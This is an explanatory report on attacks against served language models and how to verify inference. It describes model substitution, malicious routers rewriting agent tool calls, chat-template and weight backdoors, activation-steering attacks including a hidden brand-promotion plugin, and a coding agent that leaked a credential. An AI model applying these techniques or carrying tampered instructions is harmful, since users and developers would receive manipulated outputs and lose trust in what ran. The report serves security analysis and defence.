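# Attacks on AI inference, and how to verify which computation produced an output

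## How a served model produces an answer, and who can change it on the way

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it, which fixes its weights, the billions of numbers that define it. Inference is running the trained model to produce an output. Few organisations have the accelerators and engineers for this, so most people use models as a cloud service (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *From Models to Services*). An inference provider is a company that runs models and sells access to them. It takes a request over the internet and sends text back.

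Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the file, test the model, and later confirm that the file hasn't changed. But this check doesn't show how somebody else's computer produced an answer. Whoever controls part of the serving stack, which is all the software and hardware between a user's request and the model's reply, can change the answer without changing the published file. Attacks on inference exploit this. Verifying inference means giving the user good grounds to believe that a particular computation produced the answer.

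### The path of one request

A developer may send a question to an open-weight model through a router, an intermediary that passes requests on to one or more inference providers. Developers use routers to manage keys, cut costs, fall back to another model when one fails, and reach many backends through one interface (*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, 2026). The router decrypts the request and opens a separate encrypted connection to the provider, so it has the whole conversation in plain text. Its operator can reword the question, drop an instruction, change a setting, or send the request to a cheaper model under the same name. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), software on the developer's side cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. The router's logs do little to settle whether anything was changed, because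 routers also write the records that explain and bill their routing decisions, as Wang and Tian (2026) point out in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*.

The provider now has a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "system". The model can only continue a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), so a script called the chat template turns the list into the exact text the model receives. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes two models tuned from the same base that mark the user's turn differently, and says either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. The template also places the system prompt, usually at the start of the text. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that users of a finished product rarely see, and an operator can add to it, cut it or replace it. Because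 the template is a small program with conditions, the text it inserts can depend on what the user typed.

Next, the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. The vocabulary that defines this mapping comes with the weights, and a different mapping would give the same weights a different input.

In *Inside vLLM*, Gordic describes how vLLM, an open-source serving engine, processes those numbers. The server runs them through the model's layers, a process called a forward pass. Each layer computes new intermediate numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's activations. The server then uses the activations at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

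The operator has more ways to change the answer at this stage than at any other. One way is to change the copy of the weights in memory. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* explains that the engine splits weights across processors and quantizes them while it loads them. Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. If a model with 405 billion parameters, or about 810 gigabytes of weights, is split across 16 processors, each should load only about 50 gigabytes. The weights used in the computation can therefore differ from those on disk, even though a checksum of the file still matches. The operator can also load a LoRA adapter, a small file of added weights that changes the base model's behaviour, or use activation steering, which alters the activations during the computation without changing any weights. *TensorCommitments* (2026) tests against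 this last kind of interference, with an attacker who changes the computation in the middle layers but keeps the last layer's activations, where the verifier takes its fingerprint, nearly the same.

The server then converts the logits into probabilities and samples a token. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and top-k and top-p settings restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. An operator can change all of these settings and can also forbid specific tokens. Gordic describes an ordinary feature called guided decoding, in which the server sets the logits of disallowed tokens to minus infinity so that the output must fit a given format, such as the single word "Positive" or "Negative". The server appends the sampled token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it reaches a stop marker or a length limit.

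Generating one token per pass is slow, so many services use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The main model still decides which tokens are valid, as Gordic stresses, but only if the operator applies the acceptance rule correctly.

Finally, the server converts the tokens back into text and sends it to the router, which can edit it again before the developer sees it. An edit in a chat window produces a wrong sentence, but a coding agent carries out the commands a model issues, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that a tampered command runs with the developer's own authority.

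### Three degrees of control

An attacker's access determines which of the steps above they can change. Someone who runs the server, or has taken over the operator's machines, can change all of them. They can also tamper with only some requests, and stop whenever an audit looks likely.

A weaker attacker only supplies a component that the server loads, such as a set of weights, an adapter, a draft model or a chat template. The operator installs it in good faith. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, explain why this is easy. Developers typically release weights at full precision, and volunteers turn them into the smaller quantized files that people run. The usual format, GGUF, packs weights, tokenizer and template into a single file. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, containing 3,130 distinct chat templates. The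 attacker in their study changes only the template, not the weights, and needs only the ability to upload. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the attacker targets the weights instead, and can overwrite a model file somewhere between publisher and user but never sees the victim's queries or outputs. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) assumes a similar attacker, a "malicious model provider" who supplies a crafted file to an unmodified engine.

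An attacker can also exploit how the server computes without controlling any of its software. Servers normally round numbers, compile code for particular chips, and share memory between customers, and each of these practices creates a vulnerability. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) describes an attacker who corrupts individual bits of a model's weights after the server has loaded them, leaving the file on disk unchanged. In the cloud version, the attacker is another customer on the same machine who uses a hardware fault in which heavy use of one row of memory disturbs neighbouring rows.

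Many attacks on quantization and adapters belong to these two weaker positions, and they do involve prepared weights. An attacker can train weights that behave well at full precision but badly once an honest server rounds them. An adapter's added weights can carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. In such cases the file already contains the attack when it is published, and its checksum still matches because nobody changes it afterwards.

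This makes them similar to an older kind of attack, the poisoning of training data. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, cites a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 planted documents, about 0.00016% of the training tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model, reliably installed a backdoor. Lee observes that once training ends, no control at serving time can undo this. Hostile prompts are a different kind of attack. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes a user who can only send prompts and read replies from an outsider who plants instructions in web pages or emails that the model will later read. Neither attacker tampers with the server. When a poisoned model misbehaves or a hostile prompt works, the user still gets the declared model's true answer to the input it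 received, so a perfect proof of honest inference would still pass verification.

| What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | Would proof of honest inference reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the server | The machines, or control of them | Yes |
| Supplies a component | A file that the operator chooses to load | Only if the declaration names the genuine component |
| Exploits how the server computes | Prepared weights, or a place on shared hardware | Yes for weights altered in memory; for prepared weights, only if the declaration rules out the step that sets them off |
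| Poisons training data | A little of the training text | No |
| Sends hostile prompts | The input box, or a document the model will read | No |

Whether a proof exposes an attack therefore depends largely on what the provider declares. Some weights turn malicious when rounded to four bits. If the provider promised full precision but rounds them anyway, the proof fails and the user learns that something is wrong. If the provider declared four bits, the proof succeeds even though the model behaves as the attacker intended.

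### Who would do it, and for what

The attacker researchers discuss most is a provider trying to save money through model substitution, which means serving a different model from the one declared. In the standard example, given by Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a customer pays for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters and gets the 70-billion version or a heavily quantized copy. The provider needs fewer processors and keeps the money saved. The customer loses the same thing if a provider reroutes requests under heavy load without meaning to cheat anyone, a possibility they also raise.

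A reseller has the same temptation, and a second one to inflate the token counts it bills for. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to the official services and to 20 relays, their word for third-party routers, that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. The researchers could check account balances at six services, and at one of them the account was charged for the extra tokens. They could not tell whether the relays had added hidden instructions or only inflated the count. They also did not pick the relays at random, so five in twenty is not a reliable estimate for the market as a whole. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who found routers in actual use that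 can also steal secrets or manipulate the commands sent to agents.

Insiders may change a model's answers to gain influence. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on social media. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, which directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic (Newsday, 2025). The change involved editing only a few lines of text and required no access to training. The employee got round the company's existing review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

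Intruders often want credentials, such as passwords and keys. Lee reports that in March 2026 a criminal group planted a credential-stealing program in LiteLLM, widely used router software, and took cloud and code-repository secrets from those who installed it. Theft seems to have been the goal, but an intruder with that access could also alter answers.

An attacker who uploads a poisoned component can affect everyone who downloads it, and every application they build on it, without knowing who they are. Fogel and colleagues study three things such an attacker might want: subtly wrong answers, links of the attacker's choosing, and agents that quietly carry out the attacker's orders. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) had judged that tampering with activations or tokenizers needs such deep access that an insider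 or a state was the most likely culprit. This still seems right for activations on a well-run server, but it is much less convincing for a tokenizer, which a stranger can now ship in the same downloadable file as the weights.

### The claim to verify

A user would like to know that the server sampled output *y* from the declared model *M*, under the declared configuration *c*, on input *x*, and that *y* reached the user unaltered. Any one of these four claims can be false while the other three are true.

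Model identity is the claim that the server ran *M*. This claim was false in November 2026 when, according to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced the model at one of the company's endpoints with a copy modified to remove its refusals, and left the template, tokenizer and configuration unchanged.

Configuration covers everything else that shapes the computation: system prompt, template, precision, adapters, and sampling settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an example that involved no attacker. In April 2026 the company added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding product, asking for shorter replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When users complained, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found that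 the change had lowered two models' scores on one evaluation by 3%. It is debatable whether this broke a promise, since a user who has no declaration of *c* has nothing to compare the service with.

The sampling claim is that the server drew *y* by the declared rule from the probabilities that *M* computed. In August and September 2025, a latent compiler bug corrupted the top-k step for Claude Haiku 3.5 on Google's TPU chips for almost two weeks. It was one of three faults described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The model and settings were correct, but the server selected tokens incorrectly. Sampling is hard to check because a random draw can produce almost any sentence. A checker can't tell from a single odd answer whether sampling went wrong without also knowing the random numbers used to draw it.

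Delivery is the claim that nobody changed *y* on the way. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) studies relays that silently alter a response after the model has finished. It criticises defences that only look for anomalies, because a well-formed rewrite passes them, and proposes that providers sign their responses. Wu and colleagues screened 3,332 relay responses to ordinary code and setup requests and confirmed no injected content. They found four relays that returned tool calls after the request had switched tools off, though none did so in a second round. They could not tell which party caused this. Because their requests were harmless and standalone, they would have missed a relay that waits for a long session or a valuable credential before tampering. A provider's signature would establish delivery, but it would not show that the provider ran *M*.

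Zhou and colleagues give a related definition, which they call service integrity. Let $S(x)$ be the distribution of outputs that the service actually produces on input $x$, and $M(x)$ the distribution that the contracted model would produce under the published settings. For every input in some agreed workload they require

$$D\big(S(x), M(x)\big) \le \epsilon,$$

where $D$ is an agreed measure of distance between distributions. They also require that the bill match the tokens the service really consumed. Cai and colleagues set up their test more strictly, with exact equality as the hypothesis of an honest provider. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is there because of nondeterminism, the small differences between runs of the same model on the same input, which arise from different chips, different batches of requests and different low-level code. A tolerance wide enough for honest hardware also leaves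 room for a small enough cheat.

Both definitions concern distributions, while the four-part claim concerns one answer. Suppose a provider sends a randomly chosen share $q$ of requests to a substitute model $M'$. The user's answers then come from the mixture $(1-q)M + qM'$. If $D$ is total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, the mixture is at most $q$ away from $M$. If the provider diverts one request in a thousand, the distance is at most 0.001. The mixture would likely pass any practical test, even though one answer in a thousand comes from the wrong model. Evidence about the distribution therefore cannot prove the claim for any single answer, although proof for every answer would also establish the distribution.

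### Integrity and confidentiality

All four claims are about integrity, meaning whether the user got the right computation's output. Confidentiality is about who can read the prompt, the answer or the weights. Wu and colleagues note that a relay can store every conversation while returning correct answers, and none of their tests would detect it. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* separates the two even on a user's own computer, where rejecting malformed model files is one goal and keeping prompts from lingering in memory or on disk is another. Hiding the prompt from the provider also doesn't show which model ran. Zhou and colleagues observe that research on cryptographic inference generally assumes a provider who is curious but follows the rules, an assumption that a customer worried about substitution cannot make.

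The two goals can also conflict. An auditor who reruns a request on a trusted machine needs the prompt, which the user may want to keep private, and the weights, which a commercial developer will not hand over. Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code was loaded, appeals to many people partly because it is meant to serve both goals. An integrity failure can also enable theft. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) studies how to detect one such attack, in which a compromised server leaks the model's weights a few bits at a time through its choice among equally plausible words.

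## Recorded cases: swapped models, breached providers and altered responses

### The Prime Intellect substitution

At 01:24 UTC on 8 November 2026, an intruder replaced the model behind the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash endpoint at Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open-weight models. The replacement answered customers' requests for 53 hours and 11 minutes, until 06:35 UTC on 10 November. This is the clearest publicly known case of an outsider substituting a model.

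The intruder needed very little skill in machine learning. DeepSeek had released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, modify and run them, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* explains. Somebody had already published an "abliterated" copy, meaning one modified to reduce or remove refusals, and the intruder loaded that. Prime Intellect afterwards tested the modified weights on three benchmarks made up of harmful requests:

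| Benchmark | Refusals by the genuine model | Refusals by the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The company also ran GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and τ-bench, which tests whether an agent can use tools and follow rules. It says these results were "unaffected" but publishes no scores. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) calls them identical, which is a slightly stronger claim than the company's. Either way, a customer who checked the endpoint with an ordinary capability test would have seen nothing wrong.

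A few harmful requests would have been enough to expose the swap. The genuine model failed to refuse 42 of the 240 HarmBench prompts (17.5%), so it would fail to refuse five randomly chosen prompts in a row only about once in 6,000 tries, while the substitute would do so every time. But few customers have reason to send such requests to a service they pay for, and even fewer would do so every day.

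Model identity is the only part of the integrity claim known to have failed. The intruder did not change the chat template, the tokenizer or the serving configuration, so an audit of the configuration would have passed. Prime Intellect reports no fault in sampling or delivery.

The public learned of the swap through OpenRouter, the router that had sent customers' traffic to the endpoint. OpenRouter emailed the people affected, and one of them, a developer known as Theo who runs the chat service T3 Chat, posted the email, Faisal reports. Prime Intellect published its own advisory on 19 November, nine days after the swap ended. Neither account identifies who first noticed the substitute or what revealed it. The company hasn't disclosed how the intruder got in or how many requests the substitute answered.

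Prime Intellect could have compared a checksum of the loaded weights with the published one, and the two would have differed. But according to OpenRouter's email, the attacker had administrative access. An intruder with that access can usually turn off such a check or make it return the expected value, so the check only helps if it runs somewhere the intruder can't reach.

Prime Intellect found no evidence that the intruder recorded prompts or answers. Its investigators recovered every version of a proxy the intruder had used, examined the disks and memory of each machine involved, and concluded that none of this software read or copied the content of requests. Under the company's privacy policy, the endpoint also kept no request logs, which protected customers but presumably left the company with no stored answers to examine. The company contacted all affected customers and advised those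 who depended on the model's refusals to review their own outputs from the period.

### Three breached providers and two million planted secrets

Dragos, an industrial security company, was meanwhile investigating who reads the prompts that people send to AI services. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts, each containing a unique web link and working credentials, such as keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Security researchers call these planted secrets canaries. Each canary appeared in only one prompt, so if anyone used it, the researchers knew that somebody had read that prompt, and they could look up which provider had received it and when. HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026).

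*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that intruders had been stealing data from inside three providers, in one case since mid-July, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. One attacker appears to have been inside two of them at once, because the same rented server used secrets from both.

The largest breach also revealed where the thief was intercepting requests. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, each in exactly one request. The thief took every request sent in those windows, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the thief must have been copying traffic where it first arrived, before it reached the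 software that runs the model. The thief tested some of the keys within hours, then made tens of thousands of AWS calls with them, searching for more credentials and trying to create new users.

An intruder at that point may have only a copy of the traffic, but one who controls the machine that handles it could also rewrite prompts on the way in or answers on the way out. Dragos reports no altered answers from the three breached providers, but its method could not have found any, because a canary detects only someone who reads the secret and then uses it. The study therefore shows that intruders were in a position to read prompts, which is a failure of confidentiality. At Prime Intellect, by contrast, the intruder changed the answers and, as far as the company can tell, read nothing.

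Dragos traced about 2,000 routes that requests took through the market and found several hundred systems it could not identify, along with a seller that quietly adds about 1,000 tokens to every prompt. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the relays with inflated token counts had inserted text or only overbilled, but the seller that Dragos found did insert text. This is an integrity failure because the model received a different input from the one the customer wrote. The added instructions are not public, and their effect on the answers is unknown.

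Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, sellers turned on logging and collected whatever passed through. The Hacker News reports that one seller, on a home internet connection in France, found passwords in two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. The same seller also tested several AWS keys. One of the keys had come through a different router, which had been forwarding part of its traffic to the marketplace without telling its customers. The router's operator told Dragos that it has stopped doing this.

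Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab, which it does not name, had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for prompts that asked for data not to be stored or collected. The lab also opened links in prompts sent to American companies that resell its models, though a customer might have chosen an American host to keep data away from the lab. The lab may well have run the right model, but a host's promise about its own servers gives little assurance if it forwards requests to somebody else's.

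One Chinese lab, MiniMax, has since explained its handling of forwarded requests in a notice published on 24 November in response to OpenRouter's report, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). MiniMax wrote that its security monitoring had extracted links from some of these requests, stored them in security logs and automatically visited some of them. It has switched the mechanism off on the forwarding paths it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. Apart from those visits, it found no sign of disclosure to third parties in the requests it checked. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious and told users of three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

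### What OpenRouter did

OpenRouter, which had passed requests to some of the affected companies, announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers and withdrawn "zero data retention" status from 125 endpoints. That status means the provider does not routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that Dragos had flagged some of the 125 endpoints and that OpenRouter withdrew the status from others as a precaution. The company said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself, and it notified all customers who might have been affected.

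As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. They may not be the three breached providers in the Dragos study, because OpenRouter removed them "based on the results of our investigations", which also covered companies that had ignored their own data policies. OpenRouter's announcement links to notices from Novita, Together AI and Phala, which sells inference inside trusted execution environments. OpenRouter says that not every affected provider has posted publicly.

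Together AI's *Security event* (2026) discloses a leak of prompts from June and July. An AI coding agent at the company had put a credential in a public code repository, and the credential gave access to a private store of customer prompts collected for testing. According to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), an intruder downloaded the prompts, along with five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. The intruder could read the prompts long after the models had answered them, but could not use this access to change the answers.

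OpenRouter is now adapting the canary method to run such tests continuously, and it is checking network paths for providers that forward requests to third parties. Endpoints that lost their status must pass validation to regain it. Both kinds of check are useful for privacy, but only the path checks bear on integrity, since they could reveal that a different company runs the model. Neither would have caught the Prime Intellect swap, in which the expected company ran the wrong model on its own machines and nobody stole a secret.

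### Routers that rewrote commands

Researchers have caught routers changing answers. Liu and colleagues, in *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), tested 28 paid and 400 free routers to see whether they put malicious code into tool calls (the commands a model issues for other software to run) or used secrets found in a customer's traffic. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, reports that nine routers, one paid and eight free, injected malicious code. Crosley also reports that seventeen free routers used an AWS credential the researchers had planted, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50.

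In the nine cases of injection, the claim about delivery failed. The developer would have received a command that the model never wrote, even if the model was genuine, correctly configured and correctly sampled. No customer reported the injections, and the researchers found them by sending test traffic and inspecting the responses.

The overall rate of injection is 2.1%. The rate is higher among paid routers (3.6%) than free ones (2%), but the paid figure comes from a single case among 28 routers, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The study therefore gives no reason to think that paying makes a router safer or more dangerous. Liu and colleagues gathered the free routers from public communities and bought the paid ones from online storefronts, sources where one would expect more misconduct than among established companies.

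Wu and colleagues, by contrast, confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses from 20 relays. This difference could be due to chance. If 2.1% of routers inject code, a sample of 20 would contain none that do about 65% of the time. The number of responses hardly matters here, because responses from honest relays don't show whether other relays inject content.

Two of the free routers in the Liu study used triggers to evade detection, so they attacked only after some condition was met. A tester who sends such a router a few simple requests will see nothing wrong. The count of nine is therefore a minimum for the routers tested, and the true number is unknown.

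Liu and colleagues then studied routers whose operators may mean no harm. They deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens from GPT-5.4. The traffic exposed more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a second experiment, they set up weakly protected decoy routers on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* reports that the decoys drew around 40,000 unauthorised access attempts and processed about 2.1 billion tokens. The decoys also exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects.

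The developers running those 440 sessions probably did not know the decoys existed. A router can buy capacity from another router or use a stolen key, so a request may pass through a machine that neither the developer nor the first router's operator would have trusted. The decoys' operators could have rewritten any answer that passed through them. In 401 of the sessions (91%), the developer had set the agent to run commands without asking for approval, so it would have run a tampered command before anyone reviewed it.

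A company that runs its own router avoids unknown intermediaries, but then has to protect the router. Microsoft (2026) describes an intrusion at a company using LiteLLM, the router software that a criminal group had poisoned in March of that year. The intruder's code ran inside the router's process and searched its settings for model providers' keys, the router's master key, database passwords and other secrets. This stage of the attack was credential theft, but an intruder who runs code inside a router is in the same position as the nine malicious operators and could edit answers as they did.

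### Unofficial resellers in published research

People who can't buy access to a commercial model because of its price, their payment card or their country sometimes use "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to the official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), the first systematic audit of these services, identified 17 that academics had used in 187 papers. Leading conferences such as ACL, CVPR and ICLR had accepted 116 of those papers, according to the blogger gogoduck912.

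The auditors compared three representative services with the official ones on model performance and behaviour on safety tests, and checked whether their answers had the statistical "fingerprint" of the advertised model. Performance differed from that of the official service by as much as 47.21%. Safety behaviour varied unpredictably, and the services failed 45.83% of the fingerprint tests.

The first number is a maximum, so it is weak evidence about a typical request. The fingerprint result is more informative and suggests that the model served was not the one claimed, although a test from outside cannot easily distinguish a different model from the right model with a changed prompt or other settings.

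gogoduck912 concludes that between 50 and 100 prominent papers "had quietly run their experiments on a lie". The audit doesn't support a count like that. It tested three of the 17 services, at one point in time, and a service that substitutes models today may have passed requests on faithfully when a given paper's authors used it. What the audit does establish is that the results of these papers rest on answers whose origin their authors could not confirm. A wrong answer in a chat affects one user, but a wrong model in a published experiment can mislead everyone who builds on the paper, and a later failure to reproduce its results may look like ordinary variation between runs.

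### Changes made inside the company

xAI's statement put the employee's unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May 2025. Users noticed within hours, because Grok brought up South Africa in reply to posts on entirely unrelated subjects, baseball among them. The failure was one of configuration. xAI attributed nothing to the weights, and the model was following the instructions it received.

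The employee's instruction was easy to spot because it affected answers to unrelated questions. If it had affected only answers about South African politics, users would have seen a chatbot expressing an opinion, and some would have assumed that the opinion came from the training data. Careful prompt changes are harder to notice, so this case is little help in estimating how often people make them.

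xAI promised three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock. Publishing the prompt gives users something they previously lacked, a declaration to compare the service with. It doesn't prove that the server uses the published text. An insider who can change the live prompt could leave the public copy as it is.

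Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three unintended failures. One was the compiler bug that corrupted token selection. Another began on 5 August, when the company's systems started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to how the company spread its load on 29 August greatly increased the number of misrouted requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send a user's later requests to the same server as earlier ones.

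The remaining fault was a misconfiguration, starting on 25 August, of servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. Here the company was serving the model it had declared, with the right weights, but the misconfiguration changed the probabilities it sampled from.

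Users began complaining about these faults in early August, before Anthropic's own tests had detected them. At first, the company couldn't tell these reports apart from the usual complaints about quality. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Diagnosis was also difficult because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, and the company's privacy rules restricted which conversations engineers could look at. Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

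A customer in August 2025 had no way to check that statement. From outside, an intermittent fault in 1% of requests can look much the same as a provider secretly diverting 1% of requests to a cheaper model. The two differ in intent, which customers can't measure. A statistical test that detects a discrepancy shows a failure of integrity in either case, but it doesn't show that the provider cheated. Anthropic could settle the question only because it had internal records that let it trace each fault to a cause, and customers depend on the company's willingness to publish those records.

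### Cases that nobody has caught

Most of these cases were discovered through a visible sign: Grok changed the subject, Claude produced Thai characters, a thief used a planted key, and a router returned a command that no legitimate model would have generated. A provider that serves a slightly smaller or more heavily quantized version of the declared model leaves no such sign. Its answers are sensible, on topic and only a little worse on average, so no single answer looks wrong.

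This probably explains why none of the cases above includes an established provider that admitted to secretly serving a cheaper model or was conclusively caught doing so, even though the dishonest provider that cuts costs is the attacker researchers discuss most. The nearest evidence is statistical and concerns unofficial resellers. Established providers may be honest, since they have reputations and contracts to lose, or they may be cheating in the way that is hardest to detect. Both explanations would lead to the same absence of cases, so the absence is only weak evidence for either.

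None of the 3,332 responses contained injected content, so the true rate at those relays is probably below 0.1%. This estimate assumes that each response is an independent draw and that the relays treat test requests like any others. A relay that injects content only for more valuable targets violates the second assumption. Sending more simple test requests would not detect such a relay, because it would not alter the responses.

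The recorded cases also depend on which incidents people detect and disclose. The Prime Intellect case became public after a customer posted an email, three breached providers learned of their intruders from Dragos, and some affected providers had published nothing when OpenRouter made its announcement. Intrusions that companies never detect go unreported, as do model swaps that customers miss because the answers are plausible.

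## Altering activations, model code and chat templates

A checksum of the weights could have exposed the swap at Prime Intellect, but it would not detect an attack that leaves the weights unchanged and alters the activations, the model's computation graph or the chat template.

### Steering activations

Some directions in the space of a model's activations correspond to recognisable behaviours. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024, for example, that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses a request. To steer a model, an operator takes the activations $h$ at one layer and replaces them with

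$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is a fixed list of numbers called the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The later layers continue from $h'$ as if the model had produced it. The vector is usually the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as whether they ask for an answer in Spanish.

A hash of the weights can't reveal this because $v$ affects the answer without changing the weights. Even a hash of the weights in the server's memory would match.

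*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2023) introduced steering as an attack. It derived a vector from the difference between a safety-trained model and one without that training. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 97% of prompts meant to elicit abuse of minority groups. With the vector, it refused 17% and wrote toxic text in response to 83%. On a second set of harmful requests, the vector reduced refusals from 76% to 48%, while an existing attack that changed only the prompt reduced them to 16%. Steering was therefore not the strongest attack even then, and the models are now too old for us to infer much about current ones from these results. Wang and Shu suggested checking that a deployed model carries no additional files, but this doesn't protect against an operator who installs a steering file on purpose.

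### Steering vectors from strangers

Many operators now use steering vectors to change a model's activations. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) point to ready-made vectors on Hugging Face for Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and to llama.cpp, a popular inference engine with a built-in option for loading them. A stranger can therefore alter a server's activations by publishing a vector that the operator loads. Verma and colleagues expected such changes mainly from insiders and states.

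*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang et al., October 2026) studies how a dishonest supplier could hide brand promotion in a steering plugin. The supplier uploads a plugin that is described as making the model refuse harmful requests more reliably, and it does. But the plugin contains two vectors and a small controller that reads the activations and chooses between them. The controller picks the vector that strengthens refusal when a request is harmful, and the vector that favours one brand when the user asks what to buy. The user sees the plugin work as described, and the shopping advice reads normally.

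The researchers tested the plugin on five models and six brands, among them Coca-Cola, Nike and Tesla. The brand figures below are averages over the six:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, without plugin | With plugin | Shopping answers naming the brand, without plugin | With plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74% | 100% | 31% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 98% | 29% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 100% | 31% | 81% |
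| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 98% | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 92% | 96% | 36% | 77% |

Refusals rose on all five models, so a user who tests the advertised feature has good reason to keep the plugin. The paper's headline success rate, "up to 97.8%", counts every answer that names the brand, although the unmodified models already named it about a third of the time. The average increase is still large, at 49 percentage points. Yan and colleagues measured utility by perplexity, a score of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and saw no significant change. This suggests that the answers stayed fluent, but perplexity doesn't measure whether they stayed correct.

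Yan and colleagues also audited eight steering libraries and distribution formats. None checks a signature or a hash, and four can run arbitrary code when they load a file, so an attacker targeting those four wouldn't need a clever vector.

Signatures would solve only part of the problem. The attacker studied by Aidakhmetov and colleagues publishes the texts used to compute the vector, so a user can recompute it and confirm that it matches. But the attacker has already replaced 4–6% of the tokens in those texts, mostly with near-synonyms. In most cases, the resulting vectors still had their advertised effect, such as making the model answer in French. However, the steered models complied with 20–55% of harmful requests, compared with less than 11% for the clean vector in seven of eight settings. An AI model that screened the altered texts flagged only 17 of 960.

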